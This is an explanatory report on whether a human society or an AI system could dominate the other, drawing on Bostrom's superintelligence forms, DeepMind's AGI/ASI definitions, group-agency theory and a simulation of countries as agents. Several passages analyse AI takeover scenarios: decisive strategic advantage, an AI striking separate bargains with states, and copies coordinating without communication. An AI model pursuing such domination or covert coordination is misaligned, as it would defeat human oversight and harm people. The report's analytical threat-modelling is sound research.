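# Can a society be compared with a single AI system as an agent, and which could dominate the other?

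## What is being compared when a society is set against an AI system?

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often describe a contest between an AI system and humanity, and ask which would win. The question draws on the philosophy of groups, economics, military history and, more recently, observations of AI systems working in large numbers. The answer depends heavily on which people and which AI systems are being compared. One person, a company, a state and eight billion people are very different opponents, and "an AI" can mean one program answering one question or a million copies of it working together.

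The usual argument compares humans with other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth. If better brains gave humans control over chimpanzees, a machine with an even better brain should gain control over humans. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, argued similarly at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that a baby controlling its mother is the only model anyone has of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one (Fortune, 2025).

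The argument doesn't specify which humans the AI is being compared with. Bostrom himself credits human brains with producing social organisation and accumulating the technical and scientific advances that sustain modern civilisation. An unarmed person alone in a forest with a chimpanzee would not obviously dominate it. "More intelligent than humans" could therefore mean more intelligent than one person, than a human organisation, or than everyone together with everything they have built, and the conclusion depends on which is meant.

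A machine somewhat better at physics and engineering than the best person alive would beat any one person but probably lose to an organisation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a 2022 essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses the Manhattan Project as an example. The project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists anyone can name. By this reckoning, anyone who expects a slightly superhuman mind to build better weapons than a society can is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. The Manhattan Project was itself a small part of one country's war effort, so the machine would be even further from matching the whole human species.

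That factor assumes that one machine does the work of roughly one worker. AI Impacts grants that a set of AI systems with more combined ability than a large number of people could make great progress, and that a few exceptional people may matter a lot in some fields. The argument is good against a single genius-level system but much weaker against a hundred thousand copies of it.

Published definitions of advanced AI often don't specify whether the system is being compared with individuals or with humanity as a whole. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system whose cognitive abilities surpass those of "human beings" in virtually all domains, which could mean each person individually or everyone together. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind,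 have the same ambiguity. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) surveyed definitions of AGI and found no agreement among them. For example, OpenAI's charter uses economically valuable work as the measure, while a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that each such choice reflects a view of what is worth doing. Whether to compare the system with one person or a society is a similar choice, and for questions of power it may matter more than the choice of tasks.

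### Agents, societies and instances

An agent is something whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as having beliefs and goals and acting on them. Some things are agents only in certain situations, as a chess engine is when playing chess, while a person is an agent in almost all of them. A society is people together with their institutions, shared knowledge and equipment, and can range from one country to all of humanity. A society may or may not be an agent in addition to the agents who live in it, and it could be very hard to defeat even if it isn't one.

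The smallest unit of an AI system is an instance, which is one running copy of an AI model. Many instances can make up a single AI system if their actions serve the same goals and they coordinate closely enough for an observer to predict them as one agent.

Ability does not guarantee agency in an AI system either. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that a system could in theory answer questions at a superhuman level while pursuing no goals of its own. Researchers call such a system an oracle. An oracle could know more than every living expert and still never be a party to a conflict, although whoever uses it might be.

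### Outperforming, dominating, surviving

Outperforming people means doing better than they do at given tasks, while dominating them means being able to decide outcomes despite their organised resistance. Chess programs have outperformed every human player for years without dominating anyone, and many rulers have dominated subjects who were better than they were at most things.

People arguing about AI catastrophe tend to treat three contests as one: doing a task better, gaining control, and surviving somebody else's attempt at control. Survival requires much less of a society than victory does. A would-be ruler has to overcome resistance wherever it matters and keep it suppressed, while the defenders need only stay organised enough to go on resisting. Both sides can also fail, for example if an AI system launches an attack that destroys civilisation and the computers the system runs on.

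Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the extreme case of control, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds two qualifications. Such an advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because the winner might have to be safe from every existing and future attack. Even if no AI system could ever gain a decisive strategic advantage, a system could still do enormous damage. A machine that outperforms everybody also does not necessarily have such an advantage.

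### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book also classifies superintelligence by how a system outperforms human minds. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is an emulation, a computer simulation of a brain, that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller minds whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any present system, including human organisations. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

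A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom illustrates the difference with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than humans do, yet they have no complex language and cannot plan far ahead. A quality superintelligence would surpass humans in intelligence by at least as much as humans surpass elephants.

Bostrom defines superintelligence in general by comparison with the best current human minds, but he defines collective superintelligence by comparison with the best current system of any kind, including organisations. A machine could therefore be superintelligent in the general sense and still do less than a large research institute. A society is already a collective intelligence, and Bostrom suggests that present-day humanity nearly qualifies as a collective superintelligence when compared with humanity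 in the Pleistocene.

The forms also suit different work. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must happen in order, and numbers help most when people can split a problem into parts and check each part separately. Some problems have parts so entangled that neither helps much, and solving them takes higher-quality thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can do, at least as well. Somebody who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. Groups do bring more varied knowledge, but a single fast mind could try varied approaches one after another. This seems mostly right about thinking, but it leaves out a society's ability to observe and act in a great many places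 at once, which matters a good deal in a struggle for control, though hardly at all in a search for a fact.

The same notes give an example of how slowly organisations think. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop of the American chain Target, an employee can react as fast as any other human, but any intelligence the company itself applies to the theft comes from procedures it worked out months or years earlier. Similarly, a society can respond very cleverly to attacks it has prepared for, but it has to work out its response to an unforeseen attack afterwards, through slow meetings.

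It is unclear whether MegaEarth's larger population would achieve as much as the example suggests. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claimed, from personal counts of significant advances, that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. On that view, extra scientists now add almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The counts are weak evidence because the commenter had not put them online, but they show that multiplying geniuses by population involves a large assumption.

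### Google DeepMind's bars for AGI and ASI

In a report published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues specify the human unit of comparison in their definitions. They define an AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median human individual on most cognitive tasks. An ASI has to exceed large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they say an ASI should at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. That comes to a few hundred thousand person-years, about the labour of the Manhattan Project, though not all of the project's workers were experts.

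The human team is limited to 2010 technology because people with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a bar based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. Eventually no machine could clear it, because the human team could always build an ASI first and have it solve the problem. Ten years would not be enough to do that with 2010 technology. The bar is set as high as a whole research field because one ASI may consist of millions of instances, and a bar this high avoids the need to define where an individual stops and a collective begins.

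Behind both definitions stands the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that the authors use only as a guide. In its usual form it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, so simpler environments count for more.

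Both this measure and the bar for ASI concern performance. The formula has no term for what the agent owns, who takes its orders, or whether its operators can switch it off. Some of the environments contain rivals, so a high scorer should be good at struggles for control as well as at chess. But the outcome of such a struggle depends on the agent's starting position, and we can learn very little about its position in the actual world from an average over all possible worlds.

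A real contest would differ from the hypothetical one in some ways that favour the society and others that favour the AI. The society would have current technology, including other AI systems. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would be far faster than an artist in 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who had image generators. But no actual society coordinates as well as the imaginary team of experts, and no attacker would give it ten years to work on one problem. Genewein and colleagues also stress that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Experiments that can't be simulated well enough have to be run in real time, and building things takes time and energy. A machine might design a weapon in a day and then wait months for the parts, which somebody would have to agree to make.

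### Unity, resources, complexity and growth

Four quantities determine how much power a side gains over the other by performing better. Two of these are unity, the degree to which a side acts as one agent, and resources, the people, computers, energy, money and weapons it has. They work together because only the mobilisable share counts in a conflict, meaning the part of its resources that a side can direct to one purpose in the time available. A side that holds 1% of the world's resources and can direct all of it to one purpose is about level with a side that holds the other 99% but can direct only a hundredth of that.

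Complexity is the number of different parts and possible responses a side has. It is harder to score because it may both protect a society and slow it down. A complex society is hard for outsiders to predict or steer, but its own government also finds it hard to steer.

Growth matters because the other three can change during the contest. An AI system that starts with a thousandth of a society's resources, and doubles that fraction every year, catches up in ten years. After nine years it still has only about half as much as the society, and whether it catches up depends on what the society does in the meantime.

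## Can a society be an agent?

People often say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, or that one country wants another's territory. This may be shorthand for what certain managers or ministers want. In that case, a society facing an AI system is many separate agents, and predicting its behaviour has to start with them. But if a company or a state can literally have a goal and act on it, then parts of society could oppose a goal-directed machine as agents of the same general kind. The answer affects how unified a society can be, and so what share of its resources it can direct to one purpose.

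### The conditions for agency

Philosophers who study group agency consider groups ranging from two people to all of humanity (Shussett, reference entry *Group Agency*). A leading account comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 book, also called *Group Agency*. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, restates its three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its desires or goals. It can also act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions.

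The conditions don't require a brain or any feelings. A company's beliefs could be the accounts and forecasts its board has approved, and its goals could be the targets in its budget. It acts through its staff, money and contracts. List suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and rules instead of electronics. The same conditions can therefore apply to both sides of a contest between a society and an AI system.

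Many groups fail to meet these conditions. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because attributing a goal to the whole crowd would not help explain their movements. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide something for the village are harder cases, since they coordinate to produce a result, but List still counts them as individuals acting jointly. He allows the members of a group agent to have deep and lasting conflicts about its direction, as long as an observer still needs to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behavior.

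List argues that group agency is real and not a figure of speech. Economists explain firms, and some international relations scholars explain states, with the same rational choice models that they apply to people. One such model treats the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. He argues that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour must attribute beliefs and goals to the group itself, researchers have a provisional reason to think the group really has them.

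The argument depends on the quality of the explanations. A scholar might model a state as a single player because the model is simple, even though an explanation in terms of its ministries, parties and generals would be better. List accepts that the justification is provisional. Under his argument, agency has to be established separately for each group and each kind of behaviour.

### When majorities contradict each other

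An agent's beliefs have to be consistent enough to guide its actions. List and Pettit (2002) showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a group's beliefs can be inconsistent even when each member's beliefs are consistent. Suppose three voters judge the claims p, q, and "p and q".

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 | yes | no | no |
| Voter 3 | no | yes | no |
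| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each voter's answers are consistent, but a group that follows the majority on every question accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true. This happens because different majorities support p and q, and only one voter belongs to both.

List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it earlier in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. A majority of the judges may accept each premise even though only a minority accepts both. The defendant is then not held liable if the judges vote directly on liability, but is held liable if they vote on each premise and draw the conclusion from the results.

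The two procedures can give different results even when all the members agree on the conclusion. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition still has the support of two employees. If the group reasons from its majority judgments on the conditions, it will buy the guard even though every member opposes doing so.

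The problem can also arise when the questions come up at different times. In another of their examples, a political party decides by majority in January to cut taxes if it wins office, and in June to raise defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to reduce other government spending. Its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide now, but a majority may still oppose the spending cuts. Large societies face this problem constantly, because they settle thousands of connected questions at different times and often in different institutions.

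Contradictions of this kind make a group hard to predict as one agent. Even someone who knows all of the group's official positions can't predict what it will do, because that depends on which position its officials happen to consult. An opponent could exploit this by influencing which question comes up first.

### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem, but List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules can't. They considered any procedure that takes the members' judgments on a set of connected claims and produces a set of judgments for the group. They placed three conditions on the procedure:

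- *Universal domain*: it accepts every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- *Anonymity*: it gives the same result if the members swap views with each other, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

They also required the group's judgments to be as rational as the members' own. For every claim on the agenda, the group must accept either the claim or its negation (completeness), but never both (consistency). It must accept any claim on the agenda that follows logically from others it has accepted (deductive closure). The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these requirements for a group of two or more people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

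The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together imply that the group must treat any two claims with equally many supporters alike. In the table, two voters accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q", so the group must accept all three claims or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure also commits it to "p and q", which contradicts the negation it accepted. If it accepts none, completeness commits it to "p and q", and deductive closure then commits it to p, which it has not accepted.

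The same argument works for any larger group with an odd number of members. Each extra pair can consist of one person who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both, which adds one supporter to each of the three claims. In a group with an even number of members, "p and q" and its negation can have equal support. The group then has to accept both or neither, and either choice breaks a requirement.

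The theorem covers simple majority voting, two-thirds majorities, unanimity and even rule by minorities. But it doesn't imply that contradictions are common. Universal domain requires a procedure to work for every possible combination of views, so a procedure fails even if it goes wrong only on rare combinations. Systematicity is also quite a strong condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge, although later researchers proved similar theorems without it.

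### How organisations escape the theorem

Real organisations hold fairly coherent positions by giving up at least one of the requirements. Which one they give up affects what kind of opponent they make.

Companies mostly give up anonymity. They let a few directors decide the company's position regardless of what other members think, though shareholders can revolt. This quickly produces coherent judgments, since one person or a small committee can keep its own views consistent. But it also makes the company less responsive to its members and more exposed to the mistakes of the few people in charge. Anyone who deceives, bribes or replaces those people can redirect the whole company.

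Giving up systematicity lets a group treat some questions as premises. Its members vote on those and accept whatever follows, as the court does when it votes on the contract and the breach separately. This works well if everyone agrees which questions are the premises, but often they don't, because some people treat as a conclusion what others treat as a premise. The choice can decide the outcome. If the employees in the safety example voted on the premises, they would have to give up a pay rise although none of them wanted to.

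A group can also avoid contradictions if its members' opinions follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes one such pattern, called unidimensional alignment. The members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority view on every claim is then the view of the person in the middle, so the group is as consistent as that person. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring members closer to this alignment, although they cite research that questions whether it does. A society that relies on this alignment stays coherent only while its members can be ordered in this way.

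A fourth escape is to require more than a simple majority and accept that the group will have no view on some questions. If the group votes on k claims, counting a claim and its negation as one, it avoids contradicting itself by accepting only claims that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With the three claims in the table, support must exceed two-thirds, so two votes out of three are not enough and the group reaches no judgment on any of them. With ten claims, support must exceed 90%. List and Pettit warn that most groups under such a rule would be unable to get anything done.

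The remaining possibilities are to tolerate contradictions openly or to refuse to draw conclusions from the group's own judgments. List and Pettit dismiss both because such judgments could hardly guide action. That may be a little too strict for a large society. A government can cut taxes, increase defence spending and leave other spending alone, borrowing the difference for years. If it also promised to balance the budget, its actions are inconsistent with its promises, but it keeps functioning, and the contradiction hurts it only when lenders become less willing to lend.

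A group that wants to act as one on every question has to disregard its members' views on some of them, or hope that they already largely agree. It is therefore misleading to add up the intelligence of everyone in a society and assume that all of it will inform a single plan.

### Do individuals do all the acting?

Some philosophers reject this way of looking at groups. The dispute grew largely out of arguments about whether people can blame a company for what it does. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the main positions on companies. The philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions, that subordinates the intentions of individual employees and combines them into a corporate decision. When a board follows its rules and votes to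 build a factory, an observer can correctly describe the event both as people raising their hands and as the company deciding to build. In French's view, the company is therefore an agent with its own intentions.

French's account depends on a company's official structure actually governing its decisions. Many companies make important choices in informal, private conversations, so the official chart poorly describes how they decide. Still, French identifies something that makes a company more predictable than a crowd. A competitor can work out who must approve a price cut, what information they will see and what the rules require them to consider.

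The philosopher Manuel Velasquez made what Fourie regards as the strongest sustained objection to French. He argued that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation merely shapes and carries out their intentions. He later drew on a distinction, associated with the philosopher John Searle, between intrinsic and "as-if" intentionality. A thirsty person really wants water, but someone who calls a dry lawn thirsty is only describing it as if it did. According to Velasquez, individuals have intrinsic intentions because they have conscious minds, while groups have intentions only in the as-if sense. Searle held that "we intend" does not reduce to a set of "I intend" statements, but he placed even these shared intentions in the minds of individuals.

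Kirk Ludwig reached a similar conclusion by analysing language. He argues that "The neighbours pushed the car out of the ditch" describes one event to which several agents contributed, all of them neighbours, even though it sounds as if the group is a single agent. For organisations, he allows that one person can act on behalf of others, as an ambassador does when signing a treaty, because people accept the ambassador's role, but he still doesn't count the state as an agent.

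At the other extreme, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued in a 2004 article, *The State as Person in International Theory*, that states really are persons in at least one sense, because they have intentions that can't be reduced to those of individual citizens or officials. He also considered, more hesitantly, whether a state might be a kind of organism or have a collective consciousness.

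Much of this disagreement makes no difference to predictions about power. If Wendt's speculation about consciousness were true, a state's army would be no larger and its decisions no faster. Searle's distinction matters a great deal for deciding whether a company can suffer, but very little to the company's rivals, because a company with only as-if intentions can still buy them.

Responsibility is also mostly a separate matter. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks the law could fill such gaps by holding the company itself responsible. This argument is about whom to punish for an organisation's behaviour, although the prospect of punishment may change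 that behaviour.

Legal status does affect power. Fourie separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties through one's actions, from moral agency, which concerns inner motives. A corporation can own property, make contracts and sue in its own name even if French is wrong about its intentions. These are affordances, meaning rights and positions that let an actor turn ability into effects. They let a company keep its assets and agreements when its people change.

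Sceptics of group agency have a point that their opponents accept, which is that organisations act through individuals. *Group agency and social ontology*, List's summary of his work with Pettit, describes group agency as having "individualistic" foundations. This matters in practice because every order has to go through people who could refuse it, leak it or leave. To predict an organisation's power, one therefore needs to know how many refusals would stop it and how quickly it can replace the people who refuse. A company usually survives the resignation of one manager, but a government may not survive a mutiny in its army.

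### A behavioural test

These philosophical accounts don't give an observer any way to measure how far a group is an agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, May 2026) proposes one. The test is whether an observer can predict the group's joint behaviour by treating it as rational and goal-directed, regardless of what the members think or whether they see themselves as a group.

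The test compares two models of the same group. The detailed model contains every member, with their preferences and their reactions to each other. The simple model replaces the whole group with one agent that has one set of preferences. The researcher then intervenes on the members, for example by changing what some of them want, and works out the corresponding change to the single agent. The group counts as an agent if both models always give the same prediction about what it does next. In symbols, the requirement is

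$$P_{S(M;\,y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{S(M^*;\,\omega(y))}\big(V^*\big)$$

where M is the detailed model, M* is the simple model and y is the intervention on the members. The function ω translates the intervention into a change in the simple model, and τ translates the members' behaviour V into the terms of the simple model, V*. S stands for the outcomes in which every agent is responding rationally to the others. Real groups would hardly ever satisfy the equation exactly. If the two sides differ, the size of the difference gives a measure of how far the group falls short, so agency becomes a matter of degree.

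Interventions are important because many things look purposeful to someone who only watches them. A group has a goal in a useful sense if it would have acted differently in other circumstances to reach that goal. A stone trivially maximises a preference function that gives every outcome the same value, since anything it does is equally good by that standard. To exclude such cases, Jørgensen and colleagues count something as a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with its situation.

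A system can have a goal that none of its parts has. One example from Jørgensen and colleagues is the actor-critic system in machine learning, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's only goal is to get high predictions from the critic, and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. Neither aims at reward, yet Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step version, modelling the whole system as one agent maximising reward predicts the system's behaviour exactly.

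Having the same goal is not enough to make two agents act as one. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1, and both receive one point if they both choose 0, two points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Their interests are identical, and a single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. But if each person expects the other to choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they can get stuck on the worse outcome. Treating them as one agent would then give the wrong prediction, though it gives the right one if each person chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt. Similarly, even a perfectly shared interest in surviving an attack would not by itself make a society's members behave as one agent.

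### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried the test on a computer simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The largest country had 412 citizens and the smallest had 99. Each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizen i of country c had the utility, or level of satisfaction,

$$U_{ci} = a_{ci}\,q_c - b_{ci}\,q_c^2 - d_{ci}\,Q_W^2$$

where q_c is the country's own pollution and Q_W is the total for the world. The numbers a, b and d varied from citizen to citizen. Roughly, citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from everybody's.

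The one-agent model gave each country a single utility function of the same shape. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a publicity campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 of these preference changes to translate them into changes in each country's utility function, then tested the predictions on 500 new preference changes. They compared the results with a baseline that predicted pollution as if nobody's preferences had changed.

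They repeated the exercise with three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to report truthfully, and the country chooses the level that maximises its citizens' total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the random dictator rule, each country picks one citizen by lottery and follows that citizen's preferences.

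| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are the average distance between predicted and actual pollution, summed over the five countries. A one-agent model therefore predicted the countries' responses very well under two of the rules, but was worse than having no model under the other.

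This is very weak evidence about real states. The researchers built the citizens' utility functions into the simulation and gave the countries functions of the same form. Under VCG, adding up the citizens' utilities produces exactly such a function, so a perfect one-agent description is guaranteed to exist. The remaining 0.062 measures how well the neural network learned. Jørgensen and colleagues call VCG unrealistic, say they chose simplicity over realistic assumptions, and present the work as a proof of concept.

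The median result is more informative, because nothing in the set-up guaranteed it. But the citizens voted on one number, and each had a single favourite level and was less satisfied with anything higher or lower. That is close to List's case of people standing in a line, where majority voting works. A country that votes separately on taxes, defence and welfare can contradict itself in ways that a country voting only on pollution cannot. The researchers also drew the citizens' preferences at random from fairly narrow ranges, which differed between countries only by an adjustment for population, so there were no hostile regions or parties. The citizens also always responded rationally to each other.

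The one-agent model fails for the random dictator because nobody can tell in advance whom the lottery will pick. Once it has picked someone, the country acts with complete unity, because one person decides everything. The test measures whether an outsider can rely on a stable set of goals, which is related to unity at one moment but different from it. A state with an unpredictable ruler could therefore score badly on this test and still be a dangerous opponent in any particular year.

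### A company, a state and humanity

The simulation's results can't be used to grade an actual organisation, so the grades have to rest on judgment. Besides the three basic conditions, Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency that make the comparison easier: flexibility in pursuing purposes, acquiescence by the members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and the capacity to make commitments.

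A well-run company has all of these to a high degree. Its board can adopt a forecast and a target, its managers can change suppliers when prices rise, and its officers can sign contracts that bind it after they leave. An outsider who knows that a drinks company wants profit can predict roughly how it will respond to a tax on sugar without knowing anybody who works there. Such predictions work best for financial matters with a clear decision-maker, such as prices, investments and lawsuits. They work less well when departments compete for the same budget, or when nobody with authority has considered the question, such as what to do in a civil war.

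States also qualify as agents, but more unevenly. Pettit counts the states that rule over societies, and represent them internationally, as group agents. In a foreign crisis, a few people usually decide for the state, which avoids the impossibility theorem in the same way companies do. Modelling the state as one agent should work fairly well in such a crisis, but much worse across a whole programme of domestic policy, where parliaments, courts, ministries and regions settle connected questions separately.

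Elections and coups add some of the unpredictability of the random dictator rule. How much this matters depends on the issue. Almost any government will resist an invasion, so an outsider can predict that response decades ahead, but a country's tax policy may reverse after the next election. A state is therefore most like a single agent on issues where successive rulers would want the same thing and have the authority to order it.

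Even on those issues, the agent is the state, not the whole society. A country's society includes private companies, families, churches, criminals and foreign residents, and the government directs only part of what they do. It can direct more in an emergency, though this takes time and cooperation. How much of the country's resources it can mobilise depends on how far people go along with it.

Humanity as a whole barely qualifies as an agent. It has no procedure for settling what it believes or wants, and nobody can speak for it or commit it to anything. The United Nations Security Council comes closest on questions of war and peace, but any of its five permanent members can veto a substantive decision. This veto is a version of the special-majority escape, and it has the drawback that List and Pettit predict, because the Council often has no position on issues that divide the great powers.

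In the pollution model, five countries can each be an agent under VCG voting and yet together be far from forming one. Suppose each country has 200 citizens, with every preference in the middle of the range that Jørgensen and colleagues used. If each country does what is best for its own citizens given what the others do, total pollution is about 8.3 units. A single agent maximising the welfare of all 1,000 citizens would choose about 2.3. Modelling the world as one agent pursuing its people's welfare would therefore underestimate pollution by a factor of more than three.

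People do sometimes achieve things on a global scale. Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On that one issue, assuming that humanity wanted to keep its ozone layer would have predicted a good deal. But by List's standards the states look more like his villagers, who cooperate to provide something they all need while each remains a separate agent. The treaty has meetings and amendment rules, so it has the beginnings of a group agent for ozone policy, but it gives nobody authority over armies or computers.

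Humanity might become more of an agent under threat. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, discusses a puzzle about how any group becomes an agent. In Pettit's theory, individuals become a group agent when they undertake to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could do this together unless they were already a group agent. In practice, existing agents can build larger ones, as the governments that founded the United Nations did. Humanity would probably also have to start from its states and companies, and agree on who decides before deciding anything else.

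For now, an AI system in conflict with humanity would face roughly two hundred states and many companies and other organisations, some of which might take its side. It could make separate bargains with them, which is a serious weakness for the human side. But it couldn't end the conflict by defeating or persuading one leadership, because nobody has the authority to surrender for everyone else.

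## What counts as one AI system?

The human side of a conflict with AI would consist of many separate agents, and the AI side might too. When people say a chatbot did something, they may mean a file on a disk, the program running in one conversation, every program running under that name, or a dozen of those programs working together on a job. A million copies could count as one large opponent or a million small ones, depending on what they share.

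### Weights, instances, fleets and teams

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to input. The file does nothing until a computer runs it, and each running copy is called an instance. Each instance has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it works from. A company that sells access to a model runs a fleet of instances for different users. A team is a group of instances, possibly of different models, that exchange messages as they work on one task.

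| | Goals in common | Memory in common | Information in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same weights | Similar tendencies, but no particular task | What training left in the weights | General knowledge up to the end of training |
| One instance | Usually one task | Its context | Its context |
| A fleet | Only the operator's general rules | Usually nothing since training | Usually nothing about each other's work |
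| A team | One overall task, perhaps in separate parts | Whatever its members can store together | Whatever its members tell each other |

One instance is usually the safest thing to count as a single agent, although it may exist for only a few minutes. People who talk about a million copies of an AI usually mean a fleet, which rarely counts as a single agent because one instance may be bargaining for a buyer while another bargains for the seller. An observer who knew the weights perfectly but not the instructions couldn't tell which of the two would push the price up. A common operator can replace or switch off every instance, but that doesn't make the fleet one agent.

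A team comes closest to what this report means by a single AI system, because its members work on the same task. But an observer can predict the team as one agent only if its members coordinate well enough.

### Why copies might coordinate better than people

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more computing power. Three would make even a single instance more capable: faster input and output, faster thinking, and a much larger working memory. Current models can already read several books in seconds.

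The other three matter more for unity. An AI system can move from one computer to another, perhaps even while it is running, so a group could survive the loss of a building full of machines. Operators can copy an instance exactly, including its memory of what has happened since it started. An army that needs a thousand specialists has to recruit, train and persuade a thousand people, whereas an AI operator could train one specialist, copy it a thousand times, and halt the copies when the work ran out. Each copy would start with the same plan in memory and could assume that the others had it too.

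The sixth advantage is that instances can share experience directly. In the strongest version, each instance works out how its own experience should change the weights, and the operator applies the average of those changes to all of them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here w stands for the weights, g_i for the correction suggested by the experience of instance i, and η for the step size. Every instance then learns from the experience of all n. People have to put their lessons into words, and other people have to read and believe them. But Genewein and colleagues note that instances must be alike to share experience this way, and that observing another's experience isn't always enough to learn to make decisions. Companies also usually keep a model's weights fixed while customers use it.

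Copies may be able to coordinate without talking. In the game from the previous section, two people could get stuck both choosing 0 although they preferred both choosing 1. Two exact copies with the same context and no randomness in how they choose will always make the same choice. If they know this, they only need to compare the two points from both choosing 1 with the one point from both choosing 0, so they can both pick 1. Real instances meet these conditions only roughly, because their contexts differ and operators usually run models with some randomness. Thinking alike is also a handicap when copies need to do different things, since a hundred of them may all start on the same part of a job.

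Genewein and colleagues describe two societies that could grow out of these advantages. One is a huge collective of similar instances that constantly share what they know and cooperate closely. The other is a mixture of very different specialists that organise themselves through something like market competition. The second would struggle to act as one agent, much as a human economy does.

### Same weights, different purposes

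Even perfect copies of an AI system can have goals with the same wording and still be rivals. If each copy's goal is "my own task gets a pass mark", they want different things, like two candidates who each want to win the same election. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. If the goal were "as many tasks as possible get a pass mark", both copies would want the same outcome, and one could sensibly sacrifice its own task to help the other.

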